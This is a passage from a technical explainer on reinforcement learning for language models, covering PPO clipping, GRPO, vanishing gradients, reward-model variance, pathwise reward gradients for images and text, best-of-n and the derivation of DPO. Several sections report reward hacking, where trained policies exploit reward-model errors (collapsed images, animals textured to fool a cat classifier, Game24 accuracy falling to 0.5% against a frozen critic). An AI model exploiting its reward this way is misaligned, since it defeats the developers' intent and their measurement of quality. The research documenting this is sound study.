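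The approximation gets worse as the two policies move apart. PPO therefore maximises a clipped version, averaged over tokens:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

Here $A_t$ is the token's advantage, and clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. Lambert gives 0.1 to 0.2 as typical values of $\varepsilon$, and two to four gradient steps per batch. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the program drew it, a positive advantage raises that probability until it reaches 0.12, where the gradient becomes zero. A negative advantage lowers it until it reaches 0.08. Clipping doesn't block updates that move the ratio back towards 1, so if the probability of a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.07, the full gradient still applies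 and raises it.

Clipped tokens contribute nothing to the gradient, so PPO's later steps on a batch no longer follow the exact gradient, even in expectation. Developers accept this because a plain policy-gradient step can ruin the policy if it is too large. The clip only limits how far the policy moves within one batch, and the KL penalty restrains it over the whole training run.

### What GRPO changes

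The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and training with it means keeping four networks in memory: the policy, critic, reward model and reference model. *DeepSeekMath* adds that the reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. The paper introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic and calculates its baseline from the scores of other answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek then used GRPO for a large general-purpose model, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Lambert calls GRPO the go-to algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models.

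For each prompt, the policy generates a group of $G$ answers. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In an example from Lambert's lecture, four answers receive rewards of 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The rewards have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.18.

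| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.25 | +1.39 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.25 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.28 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.28 |

Every token of answer 1 gets the same advantage, 1.39, so GRPO's basic form lacks the per-token credit that PPO's critic is meant to provide. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a finer version that rewards each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps.

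The group mean includes the answer's own reward, which breaks the condition in the proof about baselines but does little harm. Lambert works through the same four rewards with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), whose baseline for each answer is the mean of the other three rewards. The advantages are 0.333, $-0.333$, 0.067 and $-0.067$, exactly 4/3 of the differences in the table. Including the answer's own reward therefore shortens the step by a quarter without changing its direction.

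Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If the four rewards were ten times closer together, at 0.575, 0.525, 0.555 and 0.545, the GRPO advantages would be the same. The division therefore gives prompts with small reward differences more influence than they have in the true gradient, which helps when success is rare. If the only correct answer in a group of 64 gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, its advantage is 7.9 with the division and 0.98 without it. *Part I* (2025), a study of techniques for training reasoning models, argues that emphasising differences within the group keeps the gradient signal reliable when rewards are sparse. But the division also magnifies noise in the reward model when the answers are about equally good.

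GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio, but the clip isn't always active. For *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek generated 64 answers per question and updated the policy only once on each batch. All ratios are 1 when that update is computed, so the clip had no effect and the update was close to REINFORCE with a group baseline.

The original objective also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, so each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token answer. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a replacement for the clip, credits a variant called Dr. GRPO with identifying a bias towards longer answers and correcting the objective.

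Other variants change the ratio. A single token with an extreme ratio can dominate the update for a long answer, so GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios. CISPO limits the weight on each token but never sets its gradient to zero. Lambert thinks the quality of the data and the reward matters most in RLHF, and the choice among these algorithms mainly affects stability, efficiency and engineering effort.

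### When every answer gets the same reward

If all the answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also zero in this case, so implementations add a small constant to it. In the two-output model at $\theta = -4$, where the policy gives the worse answer 98% of the time, 93% of groups of four contain no A. With groups of 64, 31% still contain none.

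Mohamed and colleagues show that the gradient of the expected reward equals the covariance between the reward and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, because the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero. Even without sampling error, this covariance cannot be large if the reward barely varies. In the two-output model with rewards of 1 and 0, the gradient $p(1-p)$ is exactly the variance of the reward.

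Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general bound for language models with rewards between $-1$ and 1. For any prompt,

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta J\big\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma \cdot \text{SD}(r)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the output, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits respond to the weights, and $\text{SD}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own answers. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so the gradient can vanish while the answers are still bad. A similar bound holds for PPO. Supervised fine-tuning has no such problem, because its gradient need not be small until its loss is nearly as low as it can go.

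To find out how common this is, Razin and colleagues examined seven text-generation datasets with two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, a noticeable share of prompts led to outputs with low, nearly identical rewards, because the pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards for these prompts less than for others. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning.

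Noisy gradient estimates could also explain those results, so the researchers built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs with little reward spread, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as $1/\text{SD}(r)^2$, compared with $\log(1/\text{SD}(r))$ for supervised fine-tuning.

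On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.101, and the usual adjustments (higher learning rates, more random sampling or a bonus for varied outputs) all made the result worse. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand raised the reward to 0.537. Fine-tuning with only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual training steps still led to 96% of the reward reached after full fine-tuning. The demonstration stage of RLHF therefore teaches the policy the format of an answer and also gets it to produce some answers good enough to stand out from the rest. The experiments used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback, so they don't show how severe the problem is in a full RLHF pipeline.

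### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, but the gradient depends on those gaps. Suppose a policy gives answers A and B a probability of almost 0.5 each and almost never produces the gibberish C. One reward model scores them 1, 0 and $-1$, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and $-1$. Both rank every pair correctly, but the gradient towards A is 0.25 with the first and 0.0025 with the second. The second gradient is smaller because that model's only wide gap is between C and the other two answers, and the policy almost never produces C.

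Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into theorems about training time. They show that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance under the initial policy}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

A thousandfold drop in variance thus makes the guaranteed minimum time ten times longer. This holds for the true reward as well as the proxy. The earlier bound is not enough to prove it, because a gradient that starts small might grow quickly. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small, which rules out such growth.

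Their second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, the true reward can rise arbitrarily slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model and quickly with an almost completely inaccurate one. The accurate model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good answer and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. The third shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy, since one policy may often write an answer that another never tries. The second and third theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and all three assume exact gradients.

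The experiments used sampled gradients and real language models. Razin and colleagues used a large public reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. They then put all the rewards on a common scale and used each one to train Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with RLOO.

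| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on none of the policy's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of $-0.28$ with the gain in the true reward. This negative correlation may not hold generally, because it comes from a handful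 of reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow. The best predictor of the gain in the true reward was an average of variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94.

High variance doesn't help either if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second set of experiments with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another, as the third theorem predicts. The theorems don't directly cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which might be expected to offset low variance, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for models trained with GRPO.

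The advantage of a high-variance proxy is greatest early in training. When the researchers trained on a proxy for longer, the true reward levelled off sooner than with ArmoRM itself, and could sometimes start to fall.

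## Can the reward be backpropagated after all?

A reward model is differentiable, but reinforcement learning uses only its score, not its derivatives. The writer Gwern Branwen had tried OpenAI's method on music in text notation, and in a comment on nostalgebraist's 2020 post called instead for gradient ascent "directly on the differentiable reward/environment model". Another commenter asked for examples that used human feedback, and Gwern knew of none.

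The proposal needs a pathwise gradient, which has two conditions. The reward must be a differentiable function of the output. The output, in turn, must be a differentiable function of the weights $\theta$ and of some random noise $\varepsilon$ whose distribution does not depend on the weights, so that $y = g(\theta, \varepsilon)$. The chain rule then works on each sample separately:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[r(g(\theta,\varepsilon))\big] = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\frac{\partial r}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

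Suppose the output is a single number, $y = \theta + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, and the reward is $-(y-3)^2$. At $\theta = 0$ the true gradient is 6. The pathwise estimate from one sample is $6 - 2\varepsilon$, which has a standard deviation of 2. The score-function estimate also averages 6, but its standard deviation is 9.1 even with the mean reward as a baseline, so it needs about 20 times as many samples for the same precision. The score-function estimate uses only the reward of each output, while the pathwise estimate also uses the direction in which changing the output would increase the reward. That direction contains far more information when the output is large. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and backpropagation gives a derivative for every one of them.

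### Images meet both conditions

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at each of many steps. Every step is a smooth function of the weights and the previous step's result. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used this property to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, with a method called DRaFT.

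For each update, the program draws a prompt and a noise image, runs 50 denoising steps, and passes the finished image to a reward model, which scores it. The program then backpropagates from the score through the reward model and all 50 steps to the weights. The starting noise is the only random input, so the gradient for that noise is exact. Storing every intermediate value from 50 network passes would take too much memory, so the program keeps only the input to each step and recomputes the rest on the way back. It also leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

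The exact gradient turned out not to be the most useful one. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps together, and if each step magnified the gradient by only 10%, 50 steps would magnify it 117 times. Clark and colleagues found that gradients did explode in this way. They therefore tried DRaFT-K, which backpropagates through only the last $K$ steps and treats everything before them as fixed. This gradient is biased, because it ignores how the weights affected the earlier steps. They compared the versions on HPSv2, a reward model trained on people's choices between images:

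| Training | Denoising steps the gradient passes through | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | n/a | 0.270 |
| DRaFT | 50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-10 | 10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | 5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1 | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | 1, averaged over extra noise | 0.354 |

DRaFT-LV adds fresh noise to the finished image, removes it in one step and scores the result, so it gets extra gradient estimates without generating new images. It learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 with around 10% more computation. Training on the last step alone still changes the whole image, because the model uses the same weights at every step.

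Clark and colleagues compared their methods with DDPO, a reinforcement learning method that is essentially REINFORCE applied to the denoising steps. The reward was the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that rates images from 1 to 10, and the prompts were the names of 45 common animals. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. Clark and colleagues report that their methods maximised the score more than 200 times faster.

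The images improved at first and then collapsed into near-identical high-scoring pictures. Clark and colleagues tried to prevent this by randomly disabling up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic classifier during training, but the collapse still happened. A bonus for differences between images made them more varied but lowered the aesthetic score, and could leave them overly stylised. In a separate experiment that rewarded images for being hard to compress, over-optimisation produced an octopus with more than eight arms.

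Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness and tried to avoid it while keeping the speed. In *VARD*, they show images from direct backpropagation that had degenerated into texture-like noise after 500 training steps. Their method trains a second network to predict the final reward from a half-finished image, then backpropagates through that prediction. This also works when the reward has no derivative, and they used it to change the mix of structures in generated proteins. A penalty for moving away from the original model kept the images closer to the prompt without lowering the reward on HPSv2, which was 0.359 with the penalty and 0.358 without it.

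*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also backpropagates a reward gradient through a single denoising step, with a KL penalty. It gives less weight to the early steps, which have little influence on the final image. Without this discount, the aesthetic score eventually went higher, but the images became less varied and matched their prompts less well.

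### Making a token differentiable

Text doesn't meet the second condition because the output jumps from one token to another as the model's weights change. The usual workaround, Gumbel-softmax, replaces the chosen token with a weighted mixture of tokens that varies smoothly.

Suppose a model gives "great", "fine" and "awful" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The program takes their logarithms, $-0.69$, $-1.20$ and $-1.61$, and adds random noise to each. The noise is $-\log(-\log u)$, where $u$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. If the three values of $u$ are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, the noise is $-0.19$, 1.03 and 0.37, and the totals are $-0.88$, $-0.17$ and $-1.24$. The program picks "fine", which has the largest total. This method selects each token with exactly its original probability, so far the same as ordinary sampling, but all the randomness is now in $u$, which does not depend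 on the weights.

Picking the largest total is still a jump. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with

$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $g_i$ is the noise and $\tau$ is a temperature that the developer chooses. At $\tau = 0.5$ the result is 0.18 "great", 0.73 "fine" and 0.09 "awful". The program mixes the embeddings of the three tokens in these proportions and feeds the mixture to the reward model, and to the language model as the input for the next position.

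To see the benefit of using the gradient, suppose the three tokens have rewards of 1, 0 and $-1$, and the reward of a mixture is the weighted average of these rewards. The table compares derivatives with respect to the three logits. The score-function estimate uses the mean reward of 0.3 as its baseline.

| | "great" | "fine" | "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.35 | −0.09 | −0.26 |
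| Score-function estimate from this draw | 0.15 | −0.21 | 0.06 |
| Gumbel-softmax estimate from this draw | 0.32 | −0.14 | −0.19 |

The score-function estimate makes "awful" more likely, because this draw showed only that "fine" is worse than average. Other draws would correct the error. The Gumbel-softmax estimate gets the direction right for all three tokens at once, because the reward's derivative also covers the tokens the program did not pick.

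But it is biased, because the average reward of mixtures differs from the average reward of real tokens. Lowering the temperature brings the mixture closer to a single token but makes the gradient erratic. At $\tau = 0.1$ the mixture in this example is 99.9% "fine", and the derivative for "great" drops from 0.32 to 0.009. On the rare draws where two tokens nearly tie, the derivatives are much larger than at a higher temperature.

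The straight-through trick removes the mixture from the forward calculation. The program gives the reward model the real token "fine", and during backpropagation it pretends that the input was the mixture. In code this is one line,

$$y = y_{\text{hard}} - \text{sg}(\tilde{y}) + \tilde{y},$$

where $\text{sg}$ tells backpropagation to treat its argument as a constant. The two copies of $\tilde{y}$ cancel in the value but not in the derivative. Here the gradient is the same as before because the reward is linear. With a curved reward, the trick uses the slope at the real token instead of the slope at the mixture, and neither has to match the difference between the rewards of two real tokens.

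### A test on film reviews

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) applied both versions to Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The model read the opening of a film review and continued it for up to 64 tokens, and the reward was a classifier's score for how positive the continuation was. Each method ran for 250 training steps and was then tested on 25,000 new reviews.

| Method | Mean test reward | Standard deviation | Reported gradient spread |
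|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE with straight-through | 0.763 | 0.344 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.378 | 0.050 |
| GRADE without straight-through | 0.590 | 0.393 | 68.44 |
| PPO | 0.510 | 0.313 | not given |

The straight-through version beat PPO by half, and Nel reports a gradient variance more than 14 times lower than REINFORCE's. Elsewhere Nel calls the same figures standard deviations, in which case the variance would be about 200 times lower. Either way, a low spread shows only that the estimates are close to one another, and a biased estimator can give consistent estimates that point in the wrong direction.

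Plain Gumbel-softmax did worse than REINFORCE, and its gradients exploded. Nel blames the mismatch between the mixtures used in training and the real tokens used in testing. The temperature may have made this mismatch worse. The schedule lowered it from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped at step 250, when it was still about 1.8. At that temperature, the mixture in the three-token example would be 30% "great", 45% "fine" and 25% "awful", which is far from being a single word.

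The standard deviations are wide, so individual reviews varied a great deal under every method. With 25,000 test reviews, the means are still precise for the models Nel trained. It is less clear how much they would change in a second training run, because the significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training rather than from separate runs. Computing time was about two hours for GRADE, one and a half for PPO and one for REINFORCE.

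A bigger problem is that the test reward is a proxy, produced by the same classifier whose score the policy was trained to increase. Nel reports no other evaluation of the reviews' quality. The straight-through policy also moved much further from its starting point, with a KL divergence of about 10 to 12, compared with nearly zero for REINFORCE. The training objective subtracted 0.1 per unit of KL. If the plotted KL is the quantity in that objective, the straight-through policy's penalty was over 1 point, far more than the 0.146 points it gained in reward, so REINFORCE did better on the objective both methods were supposed to maximise.

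### What backpropagation demands of a text reward

To backpropagate the reward, the developer needs the reward model's weights, because a score alone can't be differentiated. Human judgments and ordinary test suites can't be differentiated either, though a checker can sometimes be rewritten so that it can, as Clark and colleagues did with the JPEG compression algorithm. Nel's method also needs the policy and the reward model to share a vocabulary, because a mixture of tokens from one vocabulary has no meaning in another. Nel therefore built both from the same base model. PPO needs neither the reward model's weights nor a shared vocabulary.

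Backpropagating through generation also takes more memory. Once an answer is fixed text, the score-function estimator can compute the log-probabilities of all its tokens in one parallel pass. Backpropagation through generation has to follow the chain from each token to the next, and a full mixture contains a weight for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Nel kept only the 256 most likely tokens at each position and recomputed intermediate values instead of storing them, which allowed 64 tokens to fit on a single GPU. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and a longer chain also makes gradients more likely to explode, as they did for images after only 50 steps.

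Reward models learn only from real text, so their training doesn't ensure a sensible score for a mixture of "great" and "awful". The straight-through trick avoids giving the reward model mixtures, but it still relies on the reward's slope around each real token, which training doesn't constrain either.

Instead of relaxing the sample, He and Wu keep it discrete and correct the slope. Their October 2026 method chooses the weight on the slope so that the average estimate is exact for every polynomial up to a chosen degree. In the earlier example with B at 0 and A at 1, both equally likely, the degree-2 version multiplies the slope at the sampled output by 0.25. On average this uses the mean of the slopes at the two ends as a stand-in for the rise between them:

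| Reward curve, rising from 0 to 1 | Slope at B | Slope at A | Average estimate | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $z^2$ | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $z^3$ | 0 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| $3z^2 - 2z^3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The method has no temperature to tune and was the fastest in all of He and Wu's timing tests. In one test where the true gradient was known, the degree-2 version's errors had about a fifth of the spread of a tuned competitor's. A higher degree does not always help, because it can increase the variance. The experiments used count variables, such as Poisson variables, in models of images, documents and nerve-cell activity. He and Wu expect many neural networks to be locally close to low-degree polynomials. No one has tested whether a reward model is that smooth between one token's embedding and another's.

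### Generating text without tokens until the end

Another way to meet the second condition is to change the language model. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) uses a 105-million-parameter model that generates text roughly as a diffusion model generates images. The language model starts with random noise at every position, refines all the embeddings together over many steps (64 in most experiments), and converts them into tokens only at the end.

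The reward in this work is a program that checks the answer to a puzzle, so it has no derivative, and neither does the final conversion into tokens. Han and colleagues work around both problems with a differentiable critic, a network that predicts from the half-finished embeddings the probability that the answer will pass. Each update runs the model up to an intermediate step, then backpropagates the critic's prediction through only that step into the model's weights. Han and colleagues also keep generating complete answers, checking them, and retraining the critic on the results.

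On Game24, where the task is to make 24 from four given numbers, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 58.2%. A score-function method similar to GRPO reached 47.4% from the same starting point. The critic's best version also scored higher on the other three puzzles, by 0.8 to 7.1 points. GPT-2, which is about the same size and was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, still scored higher on two of the four.

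Han and colleagues also compared the two gradient estimators on the model before any reinforcement learning. They generated a set of answers, split it randomly into halves, and measured whether the average gradients of the two halves pointed the same way. The pathwise gradients agreed with 256 or more answers, while the score-function gradients looked no different from noise even with 2,048. A single large step along the pathwise gradient raised accuracy by about 4 points, but a score-function step of any length changed it by no more than about 1 point.

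This is the most direct evidence that a pathwise gradient can beat the score-function estimator in a text generator, because both estimators used the same answers. The result does not transfer simply to ordinary language models. GPT-2's score-function gradient did stand out from noise at 1,024 answers, which suggests that this estimator suits separate token choices better than continuous noise. The four puzzles also have exact checkers, and Han and colleagues say they have not tested learned rewards.

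### Does policy-gradient training already carry this signal?

In a May 2026 paper, Asadulaev and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning on language models is closer to a pathwise method than it looks. They start from the puzzle of why GRPO works well. It has no critic and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so classical theory predicts that it should do badly on long answers.

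Their explanation concerns the value gradient, the derivative of expected future reward with respect to the model's hidden state. This gradient measures how the state at one position should change to improve the rest of the answer. If the model's actions were continuous, with noise added to them, the score-function and pathwise gradients would have the same average, just as both averaged 6 in the single-number example. Backpropagation through such a model would carry an estimate of the value gradient from each position to the one before.

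Real tokens break that chain, but the derivatives that pass through attention partly replace it. In GRPO, they give the hidden states of earlier positions a signal about what came later, weighted by the advantage. Asadulaev and colleagues bound what is missing at each position by

$$C\sqrt{\frac{H_t}{\log |V|}},$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $C$ depends on the embeddings. The bound is near zero when the model is almost sure of the next token.

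They tested the idea on checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open model, taken every 50,000 steps from 50,000 to 1 million steps of pretraining. The task was to copy a label from the prompt, and the reward was the probability of the right label, so they could compute the true derivatives. From these they calculated a score predicting how much each checkpoint would gain from reinforcement learning. The score's rank correlation with the measured gain was about 0.60.

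This result gives the hypothesis moderate support, but it comes from a toy task, and the authors themselves describe the setup as partly toy-like. GRPO also never uses the reward model's derivative, so whatever passes through attention cannot include the reward model's information about words the policy did not write. The hypothesis may help explain why critic-free training works, but it does not give language models the gradient Gwern asked for.

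### Do reward gradients speed up exploitation?

A pathwise gradient is likely to exploit a reward model's mistakes sooner than a score-function update would. A score-function update can reinforce only outputs that the policy has already sampled, so a mistake in the reward model does no harm until the policy samples an output that the model scores wrongly. A pathwise gradient points towards whatever would raise the score fastest, including outputs that the policy has never produced. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by rewarding a model for images of bears, dogs and mice that an image classifier would label as cats. The trained model kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like textures, and the classifier labelled them as cats.

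Han and colleagues measured exploitation against a known true reward. In one run, they stopped retraining the critic while the policy continued to follow the critic's gradient. The predicted chance of success approached certainty while the actual success rate fell to zero. Accuracy on Game24 peaked at 49.3% and ended at 0.5%, whereas it ended at 57.5% when they kept retraining the critic. The experiment varied the critic but not the gradient estimator, so it does not show whether a score-function method would have exploited the frozen critic more slowly.

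In the image experiments, reward gradients raise the score with far fewer samples, and the collapse comes early in training. It is less clear whether they do more damage for the same increase in reward. Kang and colleagues plotted other measures of quality against the aesthetic score. DRaFT and a similar gradient method reached high scores, but the images became much less varied and matched their prompts much less well. DDPO never reached comparable scores, and it also lost variety quickly.

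In another of their experiments, each method had the same limited number of queries to the aesthetic scorer. Three of the methods were:

| Method | Uses a reward gradient? | Aesthetic score | ImageReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a KL penalty | No | 6.63 | −1.35 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | Yes | 7.80 | −1.69 |
| Kang and colleagues' method, bootstrap version | Yes | 7.87 | 1.14 |

Training did not optimise ImageReward, a separate reward model that takes the prompt into account. PPO scored badly on it even though its aesthetic score rose much less, while Kang and colleagues' method used a reward gradient and did well on both scores. The PPO result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1.30 across three runs. Even so, access to the gradient did not by itself determine how much the images degraded. How a method uses the gradient, and what keeps the model near its starting point, seem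 to matter at least as much.

For language models, faster exploitation of the reward is still an inference. The high KL of Nel's straight-through policy could mean that it writes better reviews or that it exploits the classifier more thoroughly, and the reported rewards don't show which. A proper test would train two policies on the same reward model, one using the reward model's gradient and one not, and have an independent judge compare their texts at equal reward.

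## What can replace reinforcement learning when the reward has no gradient?

Some simpler methods, like reinforcement learning, need only a score for each answer. A developer can generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, or try random changes to the model's weights and move the weights towards the changes that improve the score. When the feedback consists of comparisons, a developer can also fit the model to them directly, without scoring any new answers.

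### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ answers to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It needs no derivatives because it leaves the policy's weights unchanged. In the two-output model at $\theta = -4$, where the policy rarely gives the better answer A, best-of-64 returns A 69% of the time.

Let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than answer $y$. For $y$ to win, the other $n-1$ draws must all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$, and any of the $n$ draws could be $y$. If every single answer is rare and scores don't tie, selection therefore multiplies the probability of $y$ by $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence from the original policy works out as

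$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 0.19 nats for $n = 2$ and 3.86 nats for $n = 128$. Each doubling of $n$ doubles the cost but adds at most 0.69 nats.

The developer has to repeat that computation for every prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls the method impractical even for moderate $n$, and in its dialogue experiment the benefit levelled off at about 128 answers. Best-of-n is also vulnerable to reward hacking when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

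### Training on the selected answers

To avoid the repeated cost, a developer can fine-tune the model on the winning answers. A more general version gives each sampled answer a weight $w_i$ in the usual likelihood loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad \nabla_\theta L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Selection sets $w_i$ to 1 for the chosen answers and 0 for the rest. If the weights are the rewards and the answers come from the current policy, the gradient of the loss is the score-function estimate with its sign reversed, so a gradient descent step on this loss is a REINFORCE step. For example, fine-tuning on the maths solutions that pass a checker starts out as REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline.

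Fine-tuning on best-of-n winners also begins with a policy-gradient step, but with the reward replaced by $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the fraction of the policy's answers that a given answer beats. For $n = 4$, this weight is 4 for the policy's best answer, 0.5 for a median answer and 0.06 for one that beats only a quarter of the others.

The methods separate when training continues on the same batch. Suppose a developer draws a very large batch from a policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and trains on it until the loss stops falling. If no weight is negative, the result is

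$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto w(x,y)\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x).$$

If A and B start with a probability of 0.5 each and have rewards of 1 and 0, using the rewards as weights puts all the probability on A. With rewards of 11 and 10, the probability of A rises only to 0.52, although A is still better by one point. Weights of $\exp(r/\beta)$ avoid this, because adding 10 to both rewards multiplies both weights by the same number. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of A rises to 0.88 in both cases. Advantage-weighted regression uses these exponential weights, with the advantage in place of the reward. *EVOL* (2026), which trains a system to recommend learning paths, includes this method as one option for demonstrations of uneven quality.

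Negative weights are riskier on a fixed batch. The loss for an answer with a negative weight falls without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero, so training keeps lowering that probability. Under REINFORCE, an answer that has become rare seldom appears in the next batch, so training seldom lowers its probability further. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate when training simply raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones.

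So supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ little here. A method that draws samples, weights them, takes one gradient step and samples again is a policy-gradient method, even if the loss is labelled a likelihood in the code.

### Deriving DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no samples during training. It starts from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF, which for one prompt is

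$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying the reference policy by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting for $r$ turns the objective into

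$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

If the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0 respectively, and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy gives A a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$. With $\beta = 2$, it gives A a probability of 0.62. Training with exponential weights would reach these probabilities on an unlimited batch from the reference policy.

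For a language model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

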